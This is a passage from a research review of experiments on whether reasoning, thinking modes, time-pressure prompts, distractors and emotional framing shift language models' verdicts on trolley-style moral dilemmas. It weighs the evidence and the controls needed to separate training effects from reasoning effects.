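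The instruction to treat dignity as absolute cut o3-mini's rate of intervention to 13%, but GPT-4's only to 70%. In the switch case, GPT-4 pulled the lever every time under every instruction, while o3-mini never pulled it when told that dignity was absolute. These results count against the idea that reasoning itself drives models towards the greater good, because one would then expect o3-mini to resist this instruction more than GPT-4 did. o3-mini's answers look more like those of a model that reads a principle and applies it.

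Engel and colleagues fault o3-mini for ignoring the balancing instruction, since it intervened in 73% of runs with that instruction and 76% without guidance. This criticism seems harsh, because the instruction said that the chance to save far more people should count, so a model could follow it and still endorse most of the sacrifices. GPT-4, an ordinary model, pushed the man off the footbridge in every run under this instruction, and the averages across all three models imply that o3-mini did the same nearly every time.

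They also used a case in which a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy woman and giving them her organs. As in the footbridge case, one person dies as a means of saving five. Without guidance, GPT-4 chose to operate every time, but o3-mini, the reasoning-trained model, chose not to in 72% of its 25 runs and so was much less utilitarian. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that reasoning-trained models are generally more utilitarian.

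Medical cases also show no simple division between reasoning-trained and ordinary models. In *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues (2025) gave five medical versions of the trolley problem to 14 models, including the reasoning-trained o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama. All 14 sometimes favoured the utilitarian option, and some did so in up to 80% of their decisions. In some cases, models endorsed acts that all doctors would consider unethical, such as amputating a limb without the patient's consent. The paper is a preprint and had not been peer-reviewed.

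### Which version of the turn survives

These comparisons do not support the broad claim that training a model to reason makes it more utilitarian. In the switch case, every model Himmelreich tested recommends pulling the lever once the wording no longer interferes, so he proposes calling this a utilitarian "default" instead of a turn. He finds a default more worrying because models would give the same advice to very many users, whatever the details of their case.

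The evidence does support a narrower claim, that o3-mini and o3 endorse the push far more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when a prompt describes the footbridge case in full. Fewer refusals cannot explain the difference for o3-mini, because neither it nor the two ordinary models refused under that wording. This evidence covers one dilemma, one wording and four models from a single company. The rise in the car vignettes gives the claim some support, though nobody in those vignettes has to use one person's death to save others.

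The narrower claim fits dual-process theory only in part. The theory predicts that reflection will matter in the footbridge case and much less in the switch case, but the rates in the switch case had little room to rise. The theory would also predict a shift in the transplant case, which should provoke at least as much aversion as pushing someone off the footbridge, yet o3-mini mostly chose not to operate.

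The transplant result counts equally against the suggestion that reasoning models simply do the arithmetic. The transplant and bystander cases both set one death against five, yet o3-mini responded to them very differently. It may have learned separate answers to two famous examples, or its reasoning may have included something that distinguishes a surgeon from a bystander, such as a doctor's duty to a patient. Himmelreich could not check the models' reasoning for such considerations because OpenAI's interface hid it.

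## Experiments that switch thinking on and off in the same model

Models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in more than reasoning. Switching a thinking mode on and off in one model removes the other differences, because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. If the model's verdicts then change more than they would by chance, the cause is probably the reasoning or something else the setting alters.

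### One hundred scenarios and five models

Madur, an independent researcher, wrote 100 scenarios for such a test. Fifteen were trolley problems and similar dilemmas. Another 25 covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and 10 covered current controversies such as gene editing. The other 50 retold a smaller set of stories in different words or with a different kind of person, such as someone richer or older. Five models judged every scenario three times with thinking off and three times with it on, giving 2,963 usable answers from 3,000 requests.

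Madur asked for a verdict, then a confidence rating, the ethical theory that best described the answer, and two or three sentences of reasons. Because the verdict came first, a model with thinking switched off had to answer without reasoning first. Madur took the majority verdict from each set of three answers and counted how often it changed when he switched thinking on.

| Model | Verdicts changed | Named theories changed | Average reasoning tokens |
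|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are probably random. Within one setting, a model's three verdicts on a scenario differed for up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the theories it named differed for up to 22. Two rounds with thinking off would therefore also disagree sometimes, but Madur did not run a second round to measure how often. The true effect of thinking on verdicts could be smaller than the differences in the table.

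### The disputed scenarios

Madur also tested whether thinking makes the models agree more with one another. He measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Across all scenarios, alpha was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on.

With thinking off, the models were unanimous on 79 scenarios and split on 21. The disputed scenarios included the footbridge and loop cases, flag desecration, consensual cannibalism and a choice between AI safety and winning a race to build more capable AI. Turning thinking on raised alpha on these scenarios from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero. The number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 (*p* = 0.026), though Madur acknowledges that this result would not remain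 significant after correcting for the many comparisons he made.

The way he chose the disputed scenarios also makes a rise in agreement more likely. Some of the splits must have been accidental, and a second round would have removed them even with thinking still off. Agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios could only fall, and it did on four of them, where one model disagreed with the rest.

By Madur's counts, with thinking on, the models changed 21 verdicts on disputed scenarios (about 20%) and four on unanimous ones (1%). Random variation would also be greatest in borderline cases, so this contrast doesn't prove that reasoning caused the changes. It does show that an average over 100 mostly easy scenarios can hide a larger effect on the hard ones.

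With thinking off, only Gemini endorsed the push in the footbridge case. Gemini changed only one verdict in the experiment, on a different trolley problem, so it must have endorsed the push with thinking on as well.

### The theories that models named

Madur did not classify the verdicts as utilitarian or deontological, so his counts don't show which way the changed verdicts moved. The only evidence about direction is which theories the models named. DeepSeek called its answers utilitarian 43% of the time with thinking off and 48% with it on. GPT-5.5 went from 30% to 34%, but it also named deontology slightly more often and less popular theories less often. The other three models hardly changed. No model showed a significant shift towards utilitarianism, although with three answers per scenario the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

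A model may also name a theory that had nothing to do with its verdict. As a rough check, Madur counted terms typical of each theory in the reasoning text, such as "greatest good" for utilitarianism and "duty" for deontology, and compared the theory with the most hits to the one the model had named. The two theories matched at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude.

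Claude's low figure is weak evidence because only 25 of its 286 reasoning texts contained any of the listed words. It tended to use phrases such as "respecting the person's autonomy" instead. Anthropic and OpenAI also supplied summaries of the reasoning, while the company hosting DeepSeek and Qwen supplied the full text. The high figures are not strong evidence either, because the prompt listed the theories to choose from. A model that reasons about which theory to pick will use the matching vocabulary even if that theory played no part in its verdict.

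Thinking appeared to make some models more consistent when a story's characters changed. With thinking off, DeepSeek treated the versions of a story differently in 3 of 10 cases, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen each did so in 2. With thinking on, all three models did so in 1 case each. But some versions differed in morally relevant ways, so treating them differently was not always a bias that reasoning should remove. In one story about stealing food, for example, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and condemned a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay.

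### Why "off" and "on" are hard to define

Gemini's lowest thinking setting still lets the model reason a little, so Madur was comparing minimal thinking with slightly more. For GPT-5.5 he compared no reasoning with medium effort, a larger difference. He also told the models to analyse the scenario carefully in every prompt, with thinking on or off. A direct answer to such a prompt is not much like a gut reaction, which may have narrowed the difference between the two settings.

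Models with a switchable thinking mode often still reason when a user switches it off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens on problems from a mathematics competition with thinking on, and 4,062 with it off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found signs of reflection in the answers such models gave with thinking off, and describes the off setting as a softened form of thinking. This matters less in Madur's experiment, because anything a model wrote after its verdict could not have influenced that verdict.

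Turning thinking on can also fail to make a model reason. In a much larger experiment, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) recorded how much reasoning each request produced. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of requests. When allowed 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. Madur allowed the same model 1,024 tokens, and it again used very few. Only 1% of its verdicts changed in Madur's experiment, but this may reflect how little it reasoned, so the result is weak evidence that reasoning has no effect on its verdicts.

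These problems limit what the experiment can show about any one model. The paper is also a preprint, and no panel of ethicists checked its scenarios. But Madur has published his scenarios, code and raw answers, so others can repeat the test with more samples.

### A larger test with several levels of effort

Huang tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, on 20 dilemmas, many based on historical events. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. The models rated how acceptable each option was, using several scales and wordings. Huang rescaled the ratings to a 0–1 range and subtracted the average for the rule-following option from the average for the greater-good option. A score of +1 means complete support for the greater good, and −1 means complete support for the rule.

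Huang studied how the form of a question affects the answer, and he does not report whether reasoning made models more utilitarian. But he published a score for every dilemma and setting. The table averages these scores over the 18 dilemmas in his main analysis, for models he tested both without thinking and with thinking set above low effort.

| Model | Thinking off | Low effort | Highest setting tested |
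|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.04 | not tested | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | not tested | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.05 | not tested | −0.04 |

All three OpenAI models moved towards the cost–benefit option as their reasoning effort increased, while the Claude models barely moved. The largest rise, 0.19, is about a tenth of the full scale. Luna's score rose on 15 of the 18 dilemmas, so one unusual case cannot explain its shift. The evidence for GPT-5.4 mini is weaker, because two versions of a single dilemma about medicine account for more than half of its rise. Its score fell from −0.31 to −0.84 on a dilemma named after Robin Hood.

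This is better evidence than Madur's that thinking itself can make a model more utilitarian, because the scores measure which way the verdicts shift, and they rise with the effort setting. But the evidence comes from one company's models, and many of the 18 dilemmas are paired versions of the same story. Claude's scores also did not move, which counts against a general rule that more reasoning leads to more utilitarian verdicts.

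### How a bias towards "no" can imitate a moral shift

Huang's main finding is that tests with a single yes-or-no question can be misleading. He asked models whether they approved of an option and, separately, whether they opposed it. A consistent model should say yes to one question and no to the other, but with thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said no to almost every question.

He measured this bias as the rate of support for the cost–benefit option when "yes" expresses support minus the rate when "no" does. For Sonnet 4.5, the result was −0.91 with thinking off, close to the extreme of −1, and −0.22 with thinking on. These figures exclude many answers that didn't follow the required format.

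Suppose a model with these biases favors neither side, so that its two rates of support add up to 100%. With thinking off, it would support the option in about 5% of answers to "Do you approve?" and 95% of answers to "Do you oppose?". With thinking on, the rates would be 39% and 61%. Thinking would only have reduced the model's bias toward answering "no", but a researcher who asked only the first question would see support rise from 5% to 39% and might conclude that reflection had made the model utilitarian.

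Madur asked for a binary judgment in only one direction, so a similar bias could have produced some of his changed verdicts or hidden others. Huang's acceptability ratings avoid this problem because they don't require a yes or no.

### Ratings that change while decisions stay the same

In decisions about scarce medical treatment, thinking also affects models' explanations differently from their choices. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked models to give a kidney to one of two patients or choose between them at random. One patient had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. About 68% of human participants in an earlier study gave the kidney to the other patient, but most models chose at random nearly every time.

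Seven of the models had a thinking mode. Switching it on made five of them hold the other patient more responsible, two of them by more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Their decisions hardly changed, and most still chose at random. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable commitment to equal treatment. The choice doesn't test utilitarianism, because both patients would benefit equally, but the result shows that a model can change its moral assessment without changing its decision.

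In an informal early test, *Are Reasoning Models More Moral?*, Dalton also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet through six branching stories, 30 times each, and found that thinking made a clear difference in only one. In that story, an aggressive alien species suffers from an artificial infertility that humans can cure. Without thinking, Claude usually chose to cure the aliens and integrate them into society, but with thinking it always chose to cure and contain them. Dalton had expected thinking to change decisions more predictably.

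### Varying the amount of reasoning

If reasoning causes a shift, more reasoning should usually cause a larger one, at least up to a point. This pattern isn't clear in Madur's five models. Qwen and DeepSeek reasoned the most and changed the most verdicts, but GPT-5.5 changed six times as many verdicts as Gemini with about a sixth of the reasoning. Comparing models can't establish whether more reasoning causes a larger shift, so a test has to vary the amount of reasoning within one model.

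Effort settings are an imprecise way to vary how much a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* found that on arithmetic problems, two OpenAI models wrote roughly as much at high effort as at low. Moral answers can also change abruptly between settings. In a preliminary experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), an instruction to pursue profit raised the rate of permissive answers from OpenAI's o4-mini by about 20 percentage points at low and default effort but only 3 at high effort. Models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level. These figures are rough because each condition had ten trials, but they suggest that extra reasoning can help a model resist pressure, which is different from making it more utilitarian.

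A longer chain of thought differs from a shorter one in both length and content. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates the two with a control task. Before choosing an action, a model either reasoned about what was morally at stake or restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, with a limit of 512 tokens in both cases. In the two models tested this way, moral reasoning brought the action closer to the model's own moral judgment than restatement did, so extra computation alone could not account for the whole effect. Madur's and Huang's experiments have no comparable control, so a utilitarian shift in them could come from either the extra computation or the content of the reasoning.

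### Why larger differences between models can still be real

Madur's small effect is compatible with Himmelreich's finding that o3-mini can endorse the push far more readily than GPT-4o, because switching thinking off does not undo reasoning training. Suppose that this training raises a model's endorsement of the push from 0% to 40%, whether or not the model then reasons about the case. The model would differ by 40 points from a model without the training, but switching its thinking on and off would have no effect.

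Samway and colleagues' results on driverless-car vignettes are consistent with this. Switching thinking on in the two Qwen 3 models raised the larger-group measure much less than imitating R1's text did in the two Llama models, although the measure had less room to rise in the Qwen models.

The choice of cases also matters. Himmelreich's largest difference comes from one dilemma with one wording, while Madur averaged over 100 scenarios, most of which don't involve sacrificing anyone. A model could reverse its verdict on every footbridge-like case in Madur's set and still change only a few per cent of its verdicts.

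Researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning by testing an ordinary model and its reasoning-trained counterpart, each with and without a chain of thought. If the trained model were more utilitarian even without a chain of thought, training would have changed the answers it gives directly. If the two models differed only after reasoning, the difference would have to come from what the trained model writes before its verdict.

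## Prompts that imitate time pressure, gut reaction, distraction and emotion

Effort settings change how much a model writes before it answers. Other experimenters change the prompt instead. They tell the model that it has four seconds, ask for a gut reaction, or put an unpleasant story before the question. These prompts borrow the wording of human experiments but don't reduce the model's time or memory, so any shift in its verdicts must be explained some other way.

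### Four seconds to apply a rule

The closest copy of a human time-pressure experiment concerns broken rules, not sacrificial dilemmas. For example, if an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule's text but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet breaks its purpose but not its text. In 2023 Brian Flanagan and his colleagues had people judge such cases either within 4 seconds or after a forced wait of 15 seconds. People gave more weight to the purpose and less to the text under time pressure than after the wait. Breaking the text raised the rate of "broke the rule" verdicts by about 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after the wait. Breaking the purpose raised it by about 39 points under time pressure and 24 after the wait.

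Flanagan's group suggested that waiting lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction. If so, reflection made them stick more closely to the letter of a rule, whereas Greene describes reflection as moving people towards the greater good. However, a house rule about shoes is very different from a prohibition on killing. The people who waited also had to write a short justification, so the wait may not be the whole cause.

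Nunes and colleagues, including Flanagan, gave the same cases to language models. After each case they added either "Remember: you will only have 4 seconds to answer" or an instruction to reflect for 15 seconds. They left out the written justification, because it might have worked as a chain of thought, and accepted only a one-token answer. They first tested four models, then four newer, mostly smaller ones.

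| Model | Verdicts when told to wait, compared with when told to hurry | Human pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No detectable change | No |
| Llama 3.2 90B | No detectable change | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | More weight on text | Partly |
| Claude 3 Opus | More weight on text, slightly more on purpose | Partly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | More weight on text, less on purpose | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | More weight on text, less on purpose | Yes |
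| Qwen3 235B | More weight on purpose | No, opposite |
| GPT-5 mini | More weight on purpose | No, opposite |

Some of these changes were fairly large. When only the rule's text had been broken, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation in 54% of hurried answers and 70% of delayed ones, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 89% and 98%. When only the rule's purpose had been broken, Claude's rate rose from 18% to 24% with delay, whereas delay makes people less likely to find a violation in such cases.

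The newer models' reactions to the time instructions were inconsistent across variations of the prompt. Nunes and colleagues ran this batch with four system prompts and two ways of numbering the answers, and analysed each of these six variations separately. Claude Haiku's extra weight on the text was significant in four of the six analyses, and Qwen's extra weight on purpose was significant in two. By contrast, the text and purpose of the rule affected every model's verdicts in all six.

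Nunes and colleagues regard ignoring the time instruction as a sign of competence, since four seconds makes no difference to a model that produces one token either way. That seems too generous. The system prompts for the second batch told the models to act as participants in a psychological study, and a model that plays a hurried participant well ought to answer like one. A coding mistake also gave each run eight cases in the delay condition and four in the haste condition, the reverse of the human design. The researchers doubt that this mattered, but a model that can see its earlier answers might be influenced by how many there are.

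In a further experiment, they removed all mention of time and varied the reasoning effort of five other models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B found more violations at low effort than at medium or high. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of breaking the text fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, whereas waiting had strengthened it in people. But high effort does not guarantee much reasoning. In a small follow-up, Sonnet 5 produced a visible reasoning trace for only 3 of its 24 high-effort answers.

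### Asking for intuition-like answers

*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, comes closer to Greene's question. It compares fast, intuition-like answers with explicit reasoning on taboos, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI. Non-reasoning models were closer to human intuitions, while reasoning-enabled models tended to make consequentialist or rule-based choices, sometimes overriding people's autonomy or privacy.

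"Consequentialist or rule-based" covers both sides of Greene's divide, so this result doesn't support a general shift towards utilitarian verdicts. The reported contrast is also between different kinds of model, so a difference in training could explain it even if asking for a quick answer had no effect.

How close a model comes to human intuition also depends on the dilemma. In the footbridge case, the reasoning-trained models that Himmelreich tested came closer than GPT-4o to the split in human answers.

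### Irrelevant stories as a substitute for load

The nearest equivalent of cognitive load for a language model is unrelated text that it has to process along with the question. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested this with 30 short stories addressed to "you". Ten were pleasant, such as a slow Saturday breakfast with the newspaper, ten were neutral, such as brushing out an elaborate hairdo after a party, and ten were unpleasant, such as a drunk man who smells of urine grabbing your sleeve outside a train station.

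Each story ended with the word "Later" and led into an unrelated choice between two actions. Some choices were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Others were dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The researchers computed the probability that the model would choose the action following a common moral rule over the one breaking it. The table gives the average probabilities for the easy choices, in per cent.

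| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The paper's headline figure is a shift of about 30 points in Llama's score after an unpleasant story. But a neutral story also lowered the score by more than 20 points, so only about 9 of the 30 can be due to the unpleasantness. The emotional effect is much clearer in Qwen, because neutral stories did not lower its score and unpleasant ones lowered it by nearly 13 points compared with neutral ones. The score of GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, moved by about one point.

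Unpleasant stories lowered the scores of all four models less in the difficult dilemmas than in the easy choices. In the difficult dilemmas, Llama fell from 56.1% to 51.2% and Qwen from 63.9% to 61.4%. If the stories interfered with resolving moral conflicts, they should have had the largest effect in these dilemmas. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a score of 98% has more room to fall than one of 60%, but it doesn't support a dual-process reading.

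The direction of the effect also changed with the task. When Shaw and colleagues asked whether everyday actions were wrong, Qwen answered "It's wrong" 12% of the time with no story, 17% after a neutral story and 33% after an unpleasant one. On longer Reddit posts about personal conflicts, the stories made Qwen more lenient. It blamed the writer in 49% of cases with no story, 22% after a neutral story and 12% after an unpleasant one, so most of the drop came from adding any story at all.

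Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and in Gemma and Llama it made the effect larger. Turning on reasoning reduced the effect in easy choices but did not remove it. One of Qwen's reasoning traces includes the speculation that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" after an unpleasant experience with a roommate, followed by discussion of how that might affect the decision. This matters because the story happens to "you" and the question is what "you" would do. A model could treat the story as information about a character and predict that somebody who has had a horrible morning will behave worse, without any disruption to its own moral judgment.

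### Distracting pictures and pictures of the dilemma

Shaw and colleagues also showed two models irrelevant images, such as beautiful scenery, a wall or garbage, before the choice. Unpleasant images lowered the rate of rule-following by at most 1.6 points compared with neutral ones, so the distraction had practically no effect.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, found far larger effects, but they used pictures of the dilemma itself. They gave six models that accept both text and images each dilemma in three forms. In the first, the model read a short description. In the second, it saw a scene in the style of a sandbox video game, with the description written into the picture. In the third, it wrote a caption covering the scene and its text, then decided from that caption. Comparing the caption with the picture should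 separate the effect of seeing the scene from the effect of the extra detail.

The researchers then varied the ratio of people saved to people sacrificed, from one saved for ten sacrificed to ten saved for one. With text, the probability that Llama 3.2 90B would act rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 as this ratio increased. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. An older model, LLaVA-v1.6 34B, almost never acted when given the dilemma as text and almost always acted when given it as a picture. Captions mostly gave the same results as text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models were more consistent between text and pictures.

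Yang and colleagues conclude that images trigger something like human intuition, which overrides deliberation. The loss of sensitivity to numbers fits that account, but another of their results does not. In Greene's theory, reluctance to use a person as a means comes from intuition. When Llama read a dilemma as text, it was less willing to act if the harm was a means to saving others (a coefficient of −0.42, where negative values indicate reluctance). This reluctance shrank with captions (−0.24) and disappeared with pictures (+0.06). Pictures therefore weakened the reluctance that the theory attributes to intuition, as well as the sensitivity to numbers that it attributes to deliberation.

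A simpler explanation is that these models make less use of a description in their decisions when it appears inside a picture, even though they can read it. All six could transcribe the text with more than 95% accuracy. Refusals may also have contributed. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer the text and caption versions but hardly ever refused the pictures, so its verdicts in the different conditions come from different mixes of cases.

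### Emotions that belong to somebody else

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang attributed emotions to the narrator of a situation, whereas psychologists studying the effect of emotion on judgment put the judge in a mood, for example with pleasant photographs. They started with 4,678 contested one-line situations from Reddit, such as buying a puppy from a breeder rather than adopting from a shelter. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation with a positive and a negative emotion, producing sentences that began "Feeling joy, I am buying" or "Feeling remorse, I am buying". Seven models rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

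Positive emotions raised the ratings of Qwen3 8B by 1.21 points on average, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. The effects were much smaller in larger models. Positive emotions raised GPT-5.1's ratings by 0.12 and negative ones lowered them by 0.24, while both slightly lowered Gemini 3 Flash's ratings. In two of the seven models, negative emotions slightly raised the average rating.

Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, but not after cheating on him. Adding a negative emotion reversed a model's ranking of the reasonable and unreasonable claims in 3% to 20% of the groups. Small models again had the highest rates.

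Remorse made an act more acceptable to the model and relief made it less acceptable, even though remorse is a negative emotion and relief is a positive one. The model may be treating the emotional word as information about the narrator, which would explain these results better than the word putting the model in a good or bad "mood". A remorseful person knows that something was wrong, and a relieved one may have expected to be caught. Many people would consider these facts relevant, so a model that responds to them hasn't necessarily made an error.

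Four human annotators rated 100 of the situations in all three versions. On average, positive emotions raised their ratings by 0.20 points and negative emotions by 0.25, and only one annotator showed the pattern typical of the models. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' systematic shifts. Four people are too few to establish this, especially since the effect of negative emotions on their ratings ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. The annotators also saw every version of a situation, which may have encouraged them to rate the versions alike, while the models rated each version separately.

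Another small comparison suggests instead that models underreact to emotion. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 20 people and a set of models judged moral scenarios with different kinds of added context. Relational context moved the people most, followed by emotional context and then consequences, while most of the models reacted most strongly to consequences. The paper links this to dual-process theory and suggests that models favour justifications stated in the text over the implicit emotional cues that influence people. Whether models overreact or underreact to emotion may depend largely on whether the prompt names the emotion explicitly.

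### Imitation as an explanation

If a model told to hurry starts to reject sacrifices that it would otherwise endorse, three different processes could produce the same verdicts. The model may be imitating what hurried people write, or it may have learned from psychology papers that haste is supposed to have this effect. The instruction may also change how the model weighs the considerations, in a way that resembles what happens in people.

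In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue that models generalise to text with similar wording rather than to situations with a similar meaning. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. In one scenario, somebody cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him". Changing "shame" to "shave" moved the average human rating from −2.94 to +0.48, where negative ratings mean immoral. GPT-4's rating hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4 also rated closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito (−3.28) almost as low as closing it on an elderly neighbour (−3.47), whereas people thought the mosquito case was fine.

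If that is how models work, a time-pressure prompt that resembles a published experiment should produce the published answers. But GPT-4 did not always behave this way. When a story about breaking a wounded fighter's hand for information became one about taking his hand, GPT-4's rating rose by 1.35 points, slightly more than the human rating did. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may handle such changes better.

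The work on rules provides stronger evidence against simple memorisation. Nunes and colleagues wrote new versions of their cases, which could not have been in the models' training data, and gave them to four models and 115 people. Unexpectedly, people gave the text of the rule a little less weight in the new versions than in the old ones. So did all four models, which could not have learned this from a publication. But this experiment did not involve time pressure. The time-pressure tests used the published cases, whose human results the models may well have seen in training. The human-like reactions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could therefore be memorised, as the researchers acknowledge. Memorisation is a poor explanation for the results of Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini, whose responses shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

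### Controls that could tell the explanations apart

The most basic control is a neutral version of the prompt. Without neutral stories, Shaw and colleagues would have attributed all of Llama's 30-point drop to unpleasantness. A time-pressure experiment needs a similar control, such as replacing the time-limit reminder with a sentence of the same length saying that an earlier participant had four seconds to answer. If that sentence changes the model's verdicts as much as the original reminder does, the model is reacting to the mention of haste and not to a limit on its own answer.

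Another control would vary who feels the emotion. The drunk man at the station could grab a stranger's sleeve, or the narrator could be calm while the prompt describes the judge as disgusted. If verdicts shift only when the person whose action is being judged feels the emotion, the model is probably using it as evidence about that person.

Sacrificial dilemmas are an unusually good test of whether a model has learned dual-process theory, because the theory predicts fewer utilitarian verdicts under cognitive load, while Rehren's pooled human data show little or no such effect. An experimenter could tell a model that it is memorising a string of digits, without giving it any, and ask for a one-token verdict on the footbridge dilemma. A sharp fall in utilitarian verdicts would fit the theory much better than it fits the human data. The experimenter could also ask the model how people under load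 would answer, in a separate conversation. If the model's own verdicts follow its predictions, even the mistaken ones, it is probably imitating the effect it expects load to have.

A new human experiment would rule out memorised results more directly. Researchers could test people with a manipulation nobody has studied, keep the results private until they have tested the models, and see whether the models' judgments shift in the same way as people's. Even a match would not show whether a model had generalised from descriptions of human behaviour or gone through a comparable process itself.

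Testing whether computation matters requires giving the same model both the time instructions and a real limit on its reasoning. Nunes and colleagues gave the time instructions to one set of models and varied the reasoning effort of another, so no model faced both. A better design would test each model with and without the instruction to hurry, at both low and high reasoning effort, and record how much reasoning it wrote. If more reasoning changed the verdicts when the prompt never mentioned time, imitation of hurried people could not explain the change. If the verdicts changed only with the instruction, and by the same amount however long the reasoning was, the wording would probably be the cause.

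Researchers can also test the effects of emotion by intervening inside the model. Shaw and colleagues cite Sofroniew and others (2026), who found internal representations that become active in situations associated with particular emotions, and evidence that those linked to desperation can push a model towards unethical actions. Researchers could strengthen such a representation while keeping the prompt the same, so that there would be no added emotional words for the model to treat as part of the story. If the verdicts still changed, the explanation would have to include a change in the model's processing, although that change could be how the model imitates an emotional person.

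## Measurements of conflict in high-conflict dilemmas

Evidence of conflict in the footbridge case has to show that something in the model favoured pushing the man while something else opposed it. A prompt that mentions haste or disgust may change the model's verdict, but the change doesn't show that two inclinations competed.

### Signs of conflict and their rivals

According to *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025), people facing a moral dilemma often feel that no option is acceptable, and this conflict shows up as hesitation or delay. They may also report less confidence or change their minds, which the two-response method can detect. A long or confusing question could have all these effects without any moral conflict. Cummins and Cummins classed dilemmas as high-conflict partly because people took a long time to answer them, so slow answers to those dilemmas are not further evidence of conflict.

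Language models have rough counterparts to these signs, and each has other possible causes.

| Possible sign in a model | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| Nearly equal probabilities for the two options | A bias towards one letter or word that offsets a clear preference |
| Different verdicts on repeated runs | A high temperature, or an ambiguous question |
| Low stated confidence | A habit of giving similar numbers to every question |
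| Long reasoning | A long question, arithmetic, or checking after the model has reached its verdict |
| Reversals within the reasoning | A learned style of presenting both sides |
| An early verdict, forced by cutting the reasoning short, that differs from the final one | Reasoning that happens to list one side's arguments first |

The probabilities are especially easy to misread when a model reasons first. Suppose it reasons its way to "no" on three runs and to "yes" on two. By the time it writes the verdict, the reasoning has made that word almost certain, so its probability is high on every run even though the runs disagree. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes the general problem that a model can be confident about every token and still be uncertain about its answer. Researchers can measure this uncertainty with semantic entropy, by sampling several answers,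 grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. Three verdicts against pushing and two in favor give 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two possible verdicts.

A model can state the same confidence whether or not it reaches a verdict. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) lists 31 answers that a small Llama model gave to trolley problems. In one, the model chose to divert the trolley and stated a confidence of 8. In several others, it also stated a confidence of 8 but said there was no single right answer and never made a choice.

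### Process dissociation

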